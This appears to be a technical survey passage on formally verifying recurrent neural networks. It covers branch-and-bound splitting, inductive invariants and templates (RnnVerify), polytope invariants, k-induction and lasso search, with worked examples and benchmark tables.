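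Splitting a range is less effective in an LSTM than in a ReLU network. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero removes the gap between its linear bounds. For a smooth function of one variable, such as tanh, halving a short range cuts the gap to about a quarter. For a product of two quantities whose ranges have half-widths φ and w, parallel planes leave an error of up to φw on either side, and halving one range only halves this error.

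The bounds must also take the split into account. In the previous section's example, −ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) becomes −x in the branch x ≥ 0 and seems to reach 1 on [−1, 1]. Since x is not negative in this branch, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 keeps the upper bound valid. With β = 1 the expression is 0, the correct maximum. GenBaB uses such multipliers for all its splits, and *Closing the Loop* describes how verifiers optimise them together with the slopes of the lines.

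The published version of GenBaB (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is part of α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2023 and 2024. The gains are largest for strongly curved functions. On one feed-forward network with sine activations, GenBaB raised the share of proved properties from 4 to 60 per cent. Its LSTM tests stop at seven steps, so they do not show how well splitting works on long sequences. The refinement study of 2026, which uses a simpler splitting rule, recovered fewer LSTM samples at seven steps than at two. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) reports that verifiers typically split piecewise linear units, though splitting has also worked for general activation functions.

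### What remains when the search stops early

GenBaB keeps a list of open subproblems and discards each one once the lower bound on its margin, the amount by which the property holds, is positive. If the list becomes empty, the property is proved. If time runs out first, GenBaB counts the attempt as a failure, but the answer is only "unknown".

A search that stops early still gives a valid lower bound on the margin. The subproblems together cover every allowed input, so the smallest lower bound among the open ones holds for the original problem. Suppose the first bound was −0.30 and the search stops with two open subproblems, whose lower bounds are −0.04 and −0.02. The margin is then at least −0.04 for every allowed input. For a classifier, this leaves the label undecided. For an output bound y_t ≤ β, whose margin is β − y_t, this proves y_t ≤ β + 0.04, which is slightly weaker but may be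 good enough.

Any violation must also lie in one of the open subproblems. If the search has split only the network's inputs, these subproblems are boxes of input sequences, and the property is proved for all sequences outside them. Splits inside the cell instead give conditions such as "c_3 exceeds 0.86", and finding the input sequences that satisfy them is itself a verification problem.

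## Inductive invariants that bound the hidden state as a function of time

The methods described so far follow the network step by step, so their computation grows with the horizon, and usually their error does too. An inductive invariant avoids this growth. It is a set I of hidden states that contains the initial state and that no step of the network can leave. Since every step applies the same cell, a proof that one step cannot leave I covers all of them.

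### Three checks on one copy of the cell

Let F be the recurrent cell and X the set of allowed inputs. The set I proves a property if it passes three checks:

- start: h_0 is in I
- step: F(h, x) is in I for every h in I and every x in X
- safety: I contains no state whose output violates the property

By induction, the first two checks imply that every h_t is in I, so I contains the reachable set. The third check then proves the property for every horizon.

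Each check is a verification query ⟨P, N, Q⟩ for a small feed-forward network, because the old hidden state is now just another input.

| Check | Condition P | Network N | Violation Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | h = h_0 | none | h is outside I |
| Step | h in I, x in X | one copy of the cell | the new state is outside I |
| Safety | h in I | the output layer | the output violates the property |

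With n hidden units, the step check involves n ReLUs, whereas a network unrolled over T steps has nT. If linear inequalities define I, a state outside I violates at least one of them, so a verifier can check each inequality with a separate query. A box needs 2n queries because each hidden unit has a lower and an upper bound.

For the leaky accumulator with inputs in [−3, 3], the set [0, 6] passes all three checks for the property y_t ≤ 6. It contains 0, and the largest state reachable from it in one step is 0.5 · 6 + 3 = 6. This proves that the property holds at every time step, which no finite unrolling can do.

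A true property may still fail the step check. In the feedback loop of the first section, the leaky accumulator computes ReLU(3 − 0.5h), and from the first step on its state is 3, 1.5, 2.25 and so on, never below 1. But the set of all h ≥ 1 is not inductive, because a step from 5 leads to 0.5. No real run reaches 5, but the check has to cover every state in the set. Adding the condition h ≤ 3 removes the problem, since one step maps [1, 3] into [1.5, 2.5]. Finding such conditions is the hard part of the method. Jacoby and colleagues point out that finding suitable invariants automatically is typically undecidable, so they search only among sets of a fixed form, called a template.

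### The snapshot network

No bounded set is inductive for the accumulator, because an input of 3 takes any state B to B + 3. Jacoby and colleagues therefore let the bound depend on time. They treat the pair of hidden state and step number t as the state of the transition system, so a bound that grows with t is an ordinary invariant of this larger system. Write m for the hidden state that enters step t, so that m = h_{t-1}. For each hidden unit, the template is

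α_l(t − 1) ≤ m ≤ α_u(t − 1)

where the search has to find the two slopes α_l and α_u.

The snapshot network is the original network with two changes. An ordinary input m replaces each unit's memory, and t becomes an extra input that appears only in the constraints, with no weight connecting it to the rest of the network. A solution to the snapshot query is an x in X, a t between 1 and T, and an m within the template's bounds that lead to a violation. If there is no solution, the original network has no violation within T steps, because the query covers every step of every real run. A solution may be a false alarm, because it may combine a time and a state that never occur together. The solver also treats t as a real number and so allows times such as 2.5, which can add false alarms but can't make a proof wrong.

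Take the query whether the accumulator's output can reach 16 within five steps, and let α_u = 3.

- start: at t = 1, m = 0 and the bound is 3 · 0 = 0
- step: if m ≤ 3(t − 1) and x ≤ 3, then ReLU(m + x) ≤ 3t, which is the bound for the next step
- safety: t ≤ 5 gives m ≤ 12, so the output is at most 12 + 3 = 15

The accumulator therefore cannot reach 16. Here the snapshot query runs one exact step before it tests the output, which makes the safety check slightly sharper than testing m itself. (The step query printed in the paper leaves out the condition t ≥ 1. Without it, t = −1 and m = −6 satisfy the constraints, and the output 0 exceeds the bound of −3, so a solver would wrongly reject the invariant.)

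The snapshot network has only one copy of x, so the condition on the inputs must be either the same at every step or linear in t, such as 4t ≤ x ≤ 5t. A recorded sentence with a different vector at each step does not fit this form. Verifying it would require an input range wide enough to contain all the vectors, and the property would then cover far more than small changes to that sentence.

### Binary search for a single unit

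With one hidden unit, only a few numbers are unknown, and binary search can find each one. For the upper slope, the search starts with a wide interval, such as [−16, 16] for the accumulator, and tests its midpoint. If the step query has a solution, the bound is too tight and the slope must rise. If the step query has no solution but the snapshot query does, the bound is too loose and the slope must fall.

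| Slope | Step query | Largest output in the snapshot query | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fails | not computed | raise |
| 8 | passes | 35 | lower |
| 4 | passes | 19 | lower |
| 2 | fails | not computed | raise |
| 3 | passes | 15 | property proved |

Any slope of at least 3 and less than 3.25 would prove the property. If the threshold were 15 instead of 16, the property would be false, and the search would stop without a proof once its interval became shorter than a set tolerance. The search also stops this way when the property is true but needs a different template. The published algorithm returns "False" in both cases, so "False" means only that it found no proof.

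### Several units that depend on each other

In a layer with several units, the bound on one unit depends on the bounds on the others. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with two units and inputs in [−3, 3], over three steps:

- first unit: h_1 becomes ReLU(h_1 + h_2 − x)
- second unit: h_2 becomes ReLU(−h_1 + h_2 + x)

In this example the subscripts number the units, not the steps. Both lower slopes are 0. Suppose the upper slopes are 8 for the first unit and 0 for the second. The first unit passes, since 8(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 8t, but the second fails because it can reach 3 in a single step. Its slope has to be at least 3. With that change, the first unit can reach 8(t − 1) + 3(t − 1) + 3, which is 25 at t = 3 and exceeds the limit of 24. Its slope now has to rise to 9. (The paper raises the second slope only to 2 and states that this invalidates the first bound. Within three steps it does not,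 but a slope of 2 is still too small for the second unit.)

Binary search on one slope at a time can therefore undo its own progress. A MILP solver avoids this by choosing all slopes of a layer together. Over a box, a weighted sum is largest at a corner determined by the signs of the weights, so the largest input to each ReLU is a linear function of the slopes. An upper bound passes the step check if α_u ≥ 0 and this largest input is at most α_u t. A lower bound passes if α_l ≤ 0 or the smallest input is at least α_l t, and one binary variable encodes this choice. The solver minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones. It returns slopes that form an invariant or reports that none exist, which is a form of completeness relative to the template.

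Jacoby and colleagues write these constraints for every step up to T, and suggest using only some of the steps if the program becomes too large. For a single layer with a fixed input range, the constraints at t = 1 and t = T are enough, because both sides of each inequality are linear in t, so an inequality that holds at both of these steps also holds at every step between them.

If the snapshot query still has a solution, the invariant needs strengthening. The paper solves the MILP again with added constraints that lower every upper slope and raise every lower slope by at least a small ε. This can't succeed if the first solution was an exact minimum, since tightening every slope would give a smaller sum. One would then have to tighten the slopes that matter most for the property and let others loosen. The paper also describes a search that adjusts one slope at a time without a MILP solver.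 Each round takes less computation, but the search tends to need more rounds.

For several recurrent layers, the method works from the input towards the output and uses the bounds on earlier layers to bound the next one. The paper's example feeds the accumulator's output h_t into a second accumulator, g_t = ReLU(g_{t-1} + h_t). The property is that g stays below 60 for five steps, and it holds because g is at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45. The paper gives 9(t − 1) as the invariant for the state that enters step t. Adding up the steps shows that this bound is true, but it fails the step check. At t = 4 it allows an old state of 27, and the first accumulator can add 12, giving 39, which exceeds the next bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes the first four steps is 12. With that slope, the snapshot query at the fifth step allows 48 + 15 = 63, so no invariant of this form proves the property.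 The linear template can therefore fail on stacked layers even with two hidden units and a horizon of five.

### RnnVerify on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues built the tool RnnVerify on this method in 2020. It finds slopes with a MILP solver, then passes the step and snapshot queries to Marabou, a verifier for feed-forward networks. They benchmarked it on six networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each network had about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of 2, 4 or 8 units, followed by five ordinary layers of 32 units.

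The 2,850 queries used the same 25 constant input vectors, horizons of 2 to 20 steps and limit of 0.01 as the later star-set tests. In each query, the network's label had to keep a higher score than the label that originally came second. RnnVerify proved 1,919 queries, or 67 per cent, and left 931 undecided. The median time was 5.39 seconds, the mean 48.67 and the longest 5,701. The table shows how many of the 25 vectors RnnVerify certified at four horizons. The last column totals all 19 horizons, so its maximum is 475.

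| Recurrent units per layer | 2 steps | 4 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | All horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 475 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 336 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 23 | 16 | 15 | 329 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 240 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 64 |

Half of RnnVerify's proofs come from the two networks whose layers have only two units. On the other four, it proved 969 of 1,900 queries, or 51 per cent. With eight units in a layer, it certified almost nothing from the fourth step on. Most of those failures are due to RnnVerify's bounds, not to a lack of robustness in the network. In later experiments by Tran and colleagues, approximate star sets certified 17 vectors on the eight-unit network at 20 steps, so at least 15 of the 23 vectors that RnnVerify left undecided were robust.

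The clearest gain was in running time on long sequences. On a smaller network with one recurrent layer, RnnVerify solved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, had not finished after 24 hours. Running time could still grow with the horizon. On the network with one layer of four units, the average rose from 17 seconds at 3 steps to 264 seconds at 20. The queries have the same size at every horizon, but a larger T admits more values of t and m. Step queries to Marabou took 85 per cent of the total running time.

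These queries are also easier than most robustness questions about speech. The inputs were random vectors held constant over time, and Jacoby and colleagues say they chose the limit of 0.01 arbitrarily. Each query involves only the runner-up, so even after a proof, one of the other 18 labels could still score higher than the correct one.

This restriction also affects how to interpret the counterexamples that Tran and colleagues found to RnnVerify's answers on the small network. Tran and colleagues asked whether the label could change at all, so a counterexample that leads to a third label would not contradict RnnVerify's answer. RNSVerify, an exact tool, had also agreed with RnnVerify on every query about this network in 2020. But the choice of label seems unlikely to explain why RnnVerify's answers stayed the same when the permitted change was a hundred times larger. The question remains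 open and casts some doubt on the count of 1,919. The rerun by Tran and colleagues gives RnnVerify 2,191 proofs in total, although their figures match the originals for all six networks at each of the four horizons they print.

### A line from the origin and a constant bound

Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline at longer horizons to the template, whose bounds keep widening with t while the values of real hidden units usually do not grow much. The leaky accumulator is a simple example. A first input of 3 takes the state from 0 to 3, so the slope must be at least 3. A slope of 3 also works for every later step, because 0.5 · 3(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 3t whenever t ≥ 1. The best linear bound is therefore 3(t − 1), the same as for the accumulator, even though the leaky accumulator loses half its state at each step.

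| Step t | Largest true state entering the step | Linear template | Constant template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.625 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 5.988 | 27 | 6 |
| 100 | just under 6 | 297 | 6 |

At t = 100, the snapshot query would allow an output of 0.5 · 297 + 3 = 151.5. The linear template is enough to prove that the output stays below 7 for three steps but not for four, while the constant bound 6 proves it for every horizon. But for the accumulator, the linear bound 3(t − 1) is exact and no constant bound is inductive.

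A template of the form β + γ(t − 1) would cover both networks, with β = 0 and γ = 3 for the accumulator, and β = 6 and γ = 0 for the leaky accumulator. Its constraints are still linear, so the same solvers could handle it, with one more unknown per bound. One can also combine two invariants, because a state that satisfies both still satisfies both after the next step. For the leaky accumulator, the combined bound is the smaller of 3(t − 1) and 6, which is exact at t = 2 and close to exact afterwards.

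The linear template also fails when the network amplifies its state. Let h_t = ReLU(1.1 h_{t-1} + x_t), with the same inputs. The step check at time t requires 1.1α(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt, or α(1.1 − 0.1t) ≥ 3. The slope must be at least 5 to pass the fifth step and at least 30 to pass the tenth, and no slope passes the eleventh. The true state after ten steps is at most 47.8, so a line of slope 5 is still a correct bound there, but, as with the stacked accumulators, it is not inductive.

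### Polytopes

The constant and linear templates bound each unit separately, so they describe a box at every step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* makes a related criticism, that interval bounds for trained agents allow histories that the agent's policy can't produce. A polytope, the set of points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, can also bound combinations of units.

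The rotation example from the section on simple recurrent layers shows the difference. Each step rotates the two-unit state by 45 degrees about (10, 10) and multiplies its distance from that point by 0.9. If both ReLUs stay active on a box around (10, 10), the box is not inductive, because the rotated box extends outside the original. A much larger box, such as [0, 28] × [0, 42], is inductive, but it only loosely bounds a state that stays near (10, 10).

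A regular octagon avoids this problem because a turn of 45 degrees maps it onto itself. Writing d_1 and d_2 for the two units' distances from 10, with their signs, consider the octagon

|d_1| ≤ 0.75, |d_2| ≤ 0.75, |d_1 + d_2| ≤ 1.06, |d_1 − d_2| ≤ 1.06

One step shrinks the octagon by a tenth. Even if the inputs then shift each unit by up to 0.05, the result lies inside the original octagon, so both units stay within 0.75 of 10 forever. The proof depends on the last two inequalities, which no box template can express.

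Zhang, Shinn and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, used polytope invariants on a network that imitates a decision-making experiment in which people or animals watch moving dots and report whether the dots drift mainly left or right. The network had seven state units and ran for 110 steps, with 10 for waiting, 50 for noisy evidence and 50 for the response. It counted as having chosen a side if its last ten outputs were all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5. One property was that the network makes the correct choice whenever all the evidence lies within a given range on one side.

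In each phase the inputs stay within a fixed range, so an invariant for one phase can replace up to 50 steps of computation. The method starts with a polytope of possible states and computes its image after one step, which may consist of several polytopes because of the ReLUs. If the image lies inside the original polytope, that polytope is inductive for the phase. Otherwise the method enlarges the polytope to contain the image and tries again. If the polytope becomes so large that the property might fail, the method takes one exact step and restarts from the result.

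Each way of enlarging the polytope involves a trade-off. The convex hull is the smallest convex set that contains both the polytope and its image, but it takes a lot of computation and the process may never end. On the leaky accumulator, it would produce [0, 3], [0, 4.5], [0, 5.25] and so on, approaching [0, 6] without reaching it. The standard alternative, called widening, enlarges the polytope in bigger steps, which guarantees that the process ends but often overshoots the safe region. Zhang and colleagues instead keep the directions of the polytope's faces, push each face outwards until the image fits, and intersect the result with the smallest box that contains both sets. This avoids computing the hull, but the process may still never end.

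They tested 30 ranges of evidence, with a limit of 100 minutes for each. Interval arithmetic alone could settle 19. Of the other 11, eight had positive evidence and three had negative. The table shows how many ranges each method settled. Merging here means replacing nearby polytopes with their convex hull and undoing this where the result was too coarse.

| Method | Simple (19) | Hard, positive (8) | Hard, negative (3) | All (30) |
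|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polytopes, step by step | 19 | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| Polytopes with merging | 19 | 7 | 0 | 25 |
| Polytopes with invariants | 19 | 8 | 0 | 27 |
| Exact star sets | 16 | 0 | 3 | 19 |
| Approximate star sets | 19 | 3 | 3 | 25 |

On the positive ranges, the main difficulty was the growing number of polytopes. Invariants helped because the method could stop propagating a polytope once it had found a safe invariant around it. On the negative ranges, the polytopes themselves became too complex. The number of faces reached about 100,000 within 15 steps, and all three polytope methods ran out of time. Star sets do not store these faces explicitly and settled the same ranges in half a second. But the step check requires testing whether one star lies inside another, and existing tools do this by first converting the stars back into ordinary polytopes, which do store the faces explicitly.

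A second property concerned a single burst of strong evidence against the correct side. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 ranges, and exact star sets settled 29. The paper also reports that each method settled four ranges that the other did not, which cannot be right because the totals would then be equal. Polytopes are therefore more precise than boxes, but the experiments used only seven units, and the number of faces can grow exponentially.

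### Later work and gated cells

Jacoby and colleagues announced plans for more expressive templates and named LSTMs and GRUs as possible extensions. No published successor to RnnVerify appears to do either. In the closest later work, Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants without a template by computing sets of states step by step. They tested this on plain recurrent agents that balance a pole on a cart, and the next section explains their algorithm. Zhang and Xu cite the 2020 invariant method, but their hybrid zonotopes describe reachable sets over a given number of steps.

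The three checks apply to other recurrent cells as well as plain ones. For an LSTM, the invariant must cover both the hidden state and the memory cell, and the step query contains sigmoids, tanhs and products, which a verifier can bound above and below with planes.

Some invariants for LSTMs need no search at all. The first section's bound on a memory that starts at zero, which grows by at most 1 per step, is the linear template with slopes −1 and 1. When the inputs are bounded, a constant bound exists too. The hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so the input to each forget gate is bounded and the gate stays below some value f̄ < 1. Since the new content adds at most 1 per step, the set

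|c| ≤ 1/(1 − f̄)

passes the step check, because f̄/(1 − f̄) + 1 = 1/(1 − f̄). For f̄ = 0.95 the bound is 20, and the linear template is tighter up to step 20. For f̄ = 0.999 the bound is 1,000, which is valid for every horizon but too loose to certify a classifier's label. A useful invariant would have to link the forget gate to the memory it multiplies, so that the gate's largest value does not apply to every state at once.

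## k-induction and fixed-point search over hidden states

A true property can fail the step check because of hidden states that no run reaches. Template search looks for a smaller set that excludes those states. k-induction keeps the property unchanged but assumes that k consecutive states are good, rather than one, and checks whether the next state must be good too. Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000), in *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, described the method for digital circuits under the name "induction with depth". Their depth 0 is ordinary induction, so depth i corresponds to k = i + 1.

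### The two checks as unrollings

A hidden state is good if its output satisfies the property, and bad otherwise. Both checks are verification queries, so each describes a violation. Every input x_t comes from the allowed set X.

- base: h_0 is the initial state, h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) for t = 1, …, k − 1, and at least one of h_0, …, h_{k-1} is bad
- step: h_0 is any vector, h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t) for t = 1, …, k, the states h_0, …, h_{k-1} are good, and h_k is bad

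If neither query has a solution, the property holds for every horizon. The base check shows that the first k states of every run are good. The step check then implies that h_k is good, and applying it again to h_1, …, h_k implies that h_{k+1} is good, and so on. For k = 1, the step check is the one from the previous section, with the set of all good states as the candidate invariant.

The base query is an ordinary unrolling. The step query contains k copies of the cell and treats the starting hidden state as an extra input. The exact encoding of a ReLU needs finite bounds on its input, but a free hidden state is unbounded unless the property or a known invariant bounds it.

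Consider two units that start at zero, with inputs in [0, 0.5]:

a_t = ReLU(b_{t-1}), b_t = ReLU(0.5 a_{t-1} + x_t)

The property is a ≤ 1. For k = 1 the step check fails because the state a = 0, b = 5 satisfies the property, but the next a is 5. For k = 2 the step check succeeds. Since a_0 is at most 1, b_1 = ReLU(0.5 a_0 + x_1) is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and a_2 equals b_1, so a_2 is also at most 1. The base check holds because a_0 = a_1 = 0 when the network starts from the initial state.

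The property does not include the bound b ≤ 1, but the second copy of the cell enforces it. Whenever k-induction succeeds, the states from which the next k − 1 steps are good under all inputs form an inductive invariant. In this example, the invariant is the set of states with a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1, and k-induction finds it without a template.

A longer delay needs a larger k. If a value passes through a chain of d units before it reaches the output, the first d − 1 outputs after an arbitrary start depend on values that the property does not restrict, so the proof needs k = d. Circuits behave similarly. Sheeran and colleagues verified 11-bit counters with one, two and three pipeline stages, and the proofs needed k = 3, 7 and 11 and took 46, 283 and 526 seconds. Failed attempts at small k took much longer than the successful proof, so they recommend starting at a higher k, such as the length of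 the longest chain of delays.

### A held value that defeats every k

Increasing k does not always help. Let one unit hold its value and another add it up, both starting at zero:

m_t = m_{t-1}, c_t = ReLU(c_{t-1} + m_{t-1})

The property c ≤ 1 holds because both units stay at zero. But the step check may start from any m. With c_0 = 0 and m = 1/(k − 0.5), c is still below 1 after k − 1 steps and exceeds 1 at step k, so the check fails.

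| k | m | c after k − 1 steps | c after k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| 10 | 0.105 | 0.947 | 1.053 |
| 100 | 0.01005 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

Adding the condition m ≤ 0 repairs the proof. The new property, "c ≤ 1 and m ≤ 0", passes with k = 1 because m does not change and a non-positive m cannot raise c above 1. Finding this condition automatically is the hard part. Hosseini and colleagues suggest adapting IC3 to neural agents. IC3 is a hardware verification algorithm that derives such conditions from failed step checks.

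The false counterexample depends on the memory not decaying. If both units kept only half their value at each step, so that m_t = 0.5 m_{t-1} and c_t = ReLU(0.5 c_{t-1} + m_{t-1}), then k = 2 would suffice for non-negative states. In that case, c_1 ≤ 1 implies m_0 ≤ 1, so c_2 = 0.5 c_1 + 0.5 m_0 is at most 1.

For circuits, Sheeran and colleagues make k-induction complete by excluding runs that visit the same state twice. A machine with N states has no run through more than N different states, so if the property is true, the step check must eventually succeed. The exclusion adds on the order of k² constraints. The step check still fails here, because c changes at every step of the false run and a real-valued network has no finite bound on its number of states. Sixteen units stored as 32-bit numbers have up to 2^512 states, which is too many to give a practical limit on k.

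Their algorithm also stops when no run from the initial state can continue without repeating a state. This would settle the example, since the network's only reachable state leads back to itself. But if a third unit copied an input from [0, 1], the algorithm could no longer stop this way, because each step could produce a new state.

Even when such exhaustive search works, induction can take far fewer steps. The TU Graz lecture slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with 𝑘-induction* (2026) give the example of a program that repeatedly counts from 0 to n. The property to prove is that the counter stays below n + 1. Following the run until it repeats takes n + 1 steps, whereas ordinary induction needs one, because a counter at n returns to 0 and any smaller value rises by 1.

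### k-induction on controllers with a sliding window

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) applied k-induction to trained controllers using a tool named whiRL 2.0. The controllers had no hidden state. One of them, Aurora, is a feed-forward network with 48 ReLUs in one hidden layer that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics, such as the change in delay, for each of the last ten decisions. At every step, the newest three statistics enter the input and the oldest three drop out.

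whiRL 2.0 alternates between two searches. One looks for a violation within k steps of an initial state, and the other is the k-induction query. If neither settles the property, it increases k by 1. It sends the queries to Marabou, the verifier that RnnVerify also uses. To make the search smaller, it adds the constraint that consecutive windows must agree on the nine observations they share.

The first property was that Aurora eventually raises its sending rate if network conditions remain excellent. To prove it, whiRL 2.0 searches for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, in which Aurora doesn't raise the rate. If no such sequence exists, Aurora must raise the rate at least once in any k steps, which is stronger than "eventually". The proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. A second property, that Aurora eventually lowers the rate if conditions remain poor, needed k = 5 and took about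 4.5 hours. An earlier version of the tool could prove neither. Amir and colleagues also used k-induction on Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of streamed video, but not on DeepRM, which schedules computing jobs.

These successes are weak evidence that k-induction will work on recurrent networks. Aurora can start in any state, so Amir and colleagues treat every state as an initial state. Every state is therefore reachable, and starting the k-induction query from an arbitrary state adds no false runs. Even with fewer initial states, ten steps would replace everything in Aurora's window, whereas a recurrent network's hidden state can keep a trace of its starting value forever, as m does above.

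The same tool also searches for what Amir and colleagues call invariants, by binary search over a bound on the network's inputs or output. For example, it finds a limit on how much Aurora can wrongly lower its rate when conditions are excellent. Each bound applies to a single decision rather than the states of a whole run. The bounds showed that several copies of Aurora, trained on the same data to a similar reward, failed under different conditions. Some failed only if the highest value of one statistic was at least twice the lowest, and for others the absolute values mattered.

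### The first attempt at recurrent agents

Hosseini and Lomuscio published an algorithm in 2023 for proving that an environment always stays within a set C while a recurrent agent acts on it. The algorithm collects the actions the agent can take when its observations come from C. It then checks that none of these actions can move the environment from a state in C to a state outside it.

This check combines every state with every action, including pairs the agent would never produce. Suppose the agent takes the action a = −0.5s in state s, and the next state is s + a. If s is in C = [−1, 1], the next state is in [−0.5, 0.5]. But the separate ranges for s and a only bound the next state to [−1.5, 1.5], which extends outside C, so the check fails.

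The published pseudocode is also unsound, because it derives the range of the agent's hidden state from C without checking that observations from C keep the hidden state in that range. For example, let C be [0, 1], let the agent be the accumulator with its hidden state as its action, and let the next environment state be 0.5 + ReLU(a − 2). The algorithm assumes a hidden state in [0, 1], obtains actions in [0, 2] and returns "true", because every next state is 0.5. But starting from s = 0.5, the actions are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3.5, and the last one moves the environment to 2, which is outside C.

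The 2023 abstract reports no experiments. SAIL, the Imperial College London research group behind the work, published an interview in which Hosseini gave a moon rover as an example of an agent that needs memory and said that verification did not yet scale to systems that complex.

### Minimal and maximal invariants

Two years later, Hosseini and colleagues replaced the separate ranges with sets of (environment state, hidden state) pairs. They search for an invariant in two directions at once. Both searches compute images, where the image of a set is all the states reachable from it in one step.

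- The minimal search starts with the initial states and computes one image after another. If an image lies within the union of the earlier sets, no new states can appear, and this union is exactly the reachable set.
- The maximal search starts with the whole state space and takes images in the same way. Each image lies within the previous one. If the image after t steps contains only good states, every run is good from step t on, and only the steps before that remain to be checked.

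If an image of the initial states contains a bad state, the property is false. (The published pseudocode starts this check at step 1, so it misses violations in the initial states themselves.) The recursive MILP can represent all these sets exactly. Boxes work too, but they can only prove the property, not refute it.

The minimal search must check that for every new state, some older run leads to it. This is harder than an ordinary verification query because a MILP solver looks for a single assignment of values.

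Both searches have difficulty with the leaky accumulator. The maximal search can't start from all non-negative numbers, because one step maps [0, ∞) onto itself. In the table, it therefore starts from [0, 10], which contains the initial state and which no step can leave.

| Step | Minimal search | Maximal search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | [0, 10] |
| 1 | [0, 3] | [0, 8] |
| 2 | [0, 4.5] | [0, 7] |
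| 3 | [0, 5.25] | [0, 6.5] |
| 4 | [0, 5.625] | [0, 6.25] |
| 5 | [0, 5.8125] | [0, 6.125] |
| 6 | [0, 5.90625] | [0, 6.0625] |

The minimal search never ends, as with the growing convex hulls in the previous section. The maximal search proves h ≤ 6.1 at the sixth step, but it can never prove h ≤ 6, because its upper bound, 6 + 4 · 0.5^t, always exceeds 6. A one-step induction check does prove h ≤ 6, because [0, 6] is inductive.

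The name "maximal" is therefore slightly misleading. A search for the largest invariant containing only good states would start with all good states and repeatedly remove those from which some input leads out of the set. For h ≤ 6, this search removes nothing and stops after the first pass.

The next table compares the methods on the examples in this section. The maximal search starts from [0, 10] for each unit, except in the second row, where it starts from all non-negative states because no step-closed box with m > 0 exists.

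| Network and property | k-induction | Minimal search | Maximal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pair, a ≤ 1 | k = 2 | never ends | never ends |
| Held value, c ≤ 1 | fails for every k | proved at step 1 | never ends |
| Leaky accumulator, h ≤ 6.1 | k = 1 | never ends | proved at step 6 |
| Leaky accumulator, h ≤ 6 | k = 1 | never ends | never ends |

Whenever the maximal search succeeds at step t ≥ 1 and the first t states are good, k-induction with k = t succeeds on the same state space. Every state is good after t steps, whatever the starting state, so k-induction doesn't need its assumption that the earlier states are good. That assumption lets it prove a ≤ 1 and h ≤ 6. The minimal search instead considers only states that real runs reach, so an impossible value of m cannot affect its result.

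### Lasso search and temporal properties

Invariants prove that a property always holds. Refuting a claim that a property eventually holds requires an infinite run on which it never does. A lasso describes such a run finitely, as a path that reaches some state and later returns to exactly the same state, without the property holding at any point. Repeating the inputs between the two visits keeps the run in this loop forever. For example, the leaky accumulator stays at 0 when every input is 0, which refutes the claim that its state eventually exceeds 1.

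Hosseini and colleagues combine lasso search and invariants with plain unrolling. The table below lists the answers each method can give, according to their paper. In every case the method may also return "unknown". In the last row, C must hold up to and including the step at which A first holds, or forever if A never does.

| Property | Unrolling | Lasso search | Inductive invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
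| C always holds | refute | neither | prove |
| C eventually holds | prove | refute | refute |
| A holds until C does | prove or refute | refute | refute |
| C holds until A releases it | prove or refute | refute | prove |

Unrolling proves "eventually C" if every run reaches C within the chosen number of steps. An invariant refutes this property by showing that C never holds on any run.

Hosseini and colleagues call lasso search complete, arguing that it returns "false" only when a lasso exists. That is a claim about the correctness of its refutations, which is different from completeness as used here. A property can be false even when no lasso exists. If the leaky accumulator always receives the input 3, its state approaches 6 without reaching it or repeating, so the claim "the state eventually reaches 6" is false, but no search will find a loop. The undecidability theorem discussed in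 a later section implies that no method can settle every property of this kind.

The published algorithm can also return "false" when there is no lasso. At each step, it computes the set of states on runs that have not yet satisfied C, and reports a lasso if this set overlaps an earlier one. But two different runs can visit the same state at different times. Suppose the accumulator starts anywhere in [0, 1] and always receives the input 1. The claim is that its state eventually reaches 3, which every run does within three steps. The first two sets, [0, 1] and [1, 2], share the state 1, so the algorithm returns "false". A correct search must require both visits to lie on the same run, as the paper's definition of a lasso does. A MILP can express this by setting the variables of two steps equal.

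The paper's argument for refuting the last property in the table mixes runs in the same way, using one run on which A never holds and possibly another on which C fails. Every violation of that property occurs after finitely many steps, so unrolling can find it and lasso search is unnecessary.

### Experiments without a horizon

In 2025, Hosseini and colleagues reported the first experiments verifying recurrent agents against properties with no horizon. In one task, an agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The property was that the pole's angle θ never exceeds ε and the cart always stays within 1 of the centre. The search could run for at most nine steps and 10,000 seconds. Each cell gives the result, the step at which the search ended and the time in seconds.

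| Agent | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 16 units | false, step 2 (2.7) | false, step 1 (2.3) | false, step 1 (2.0) | false, step 1 (2.3) |
| One layer, 32 units | minimal invariant, step 3 (41.3) | timeout | no invariant, step 8 (7,571.2) | timeout |
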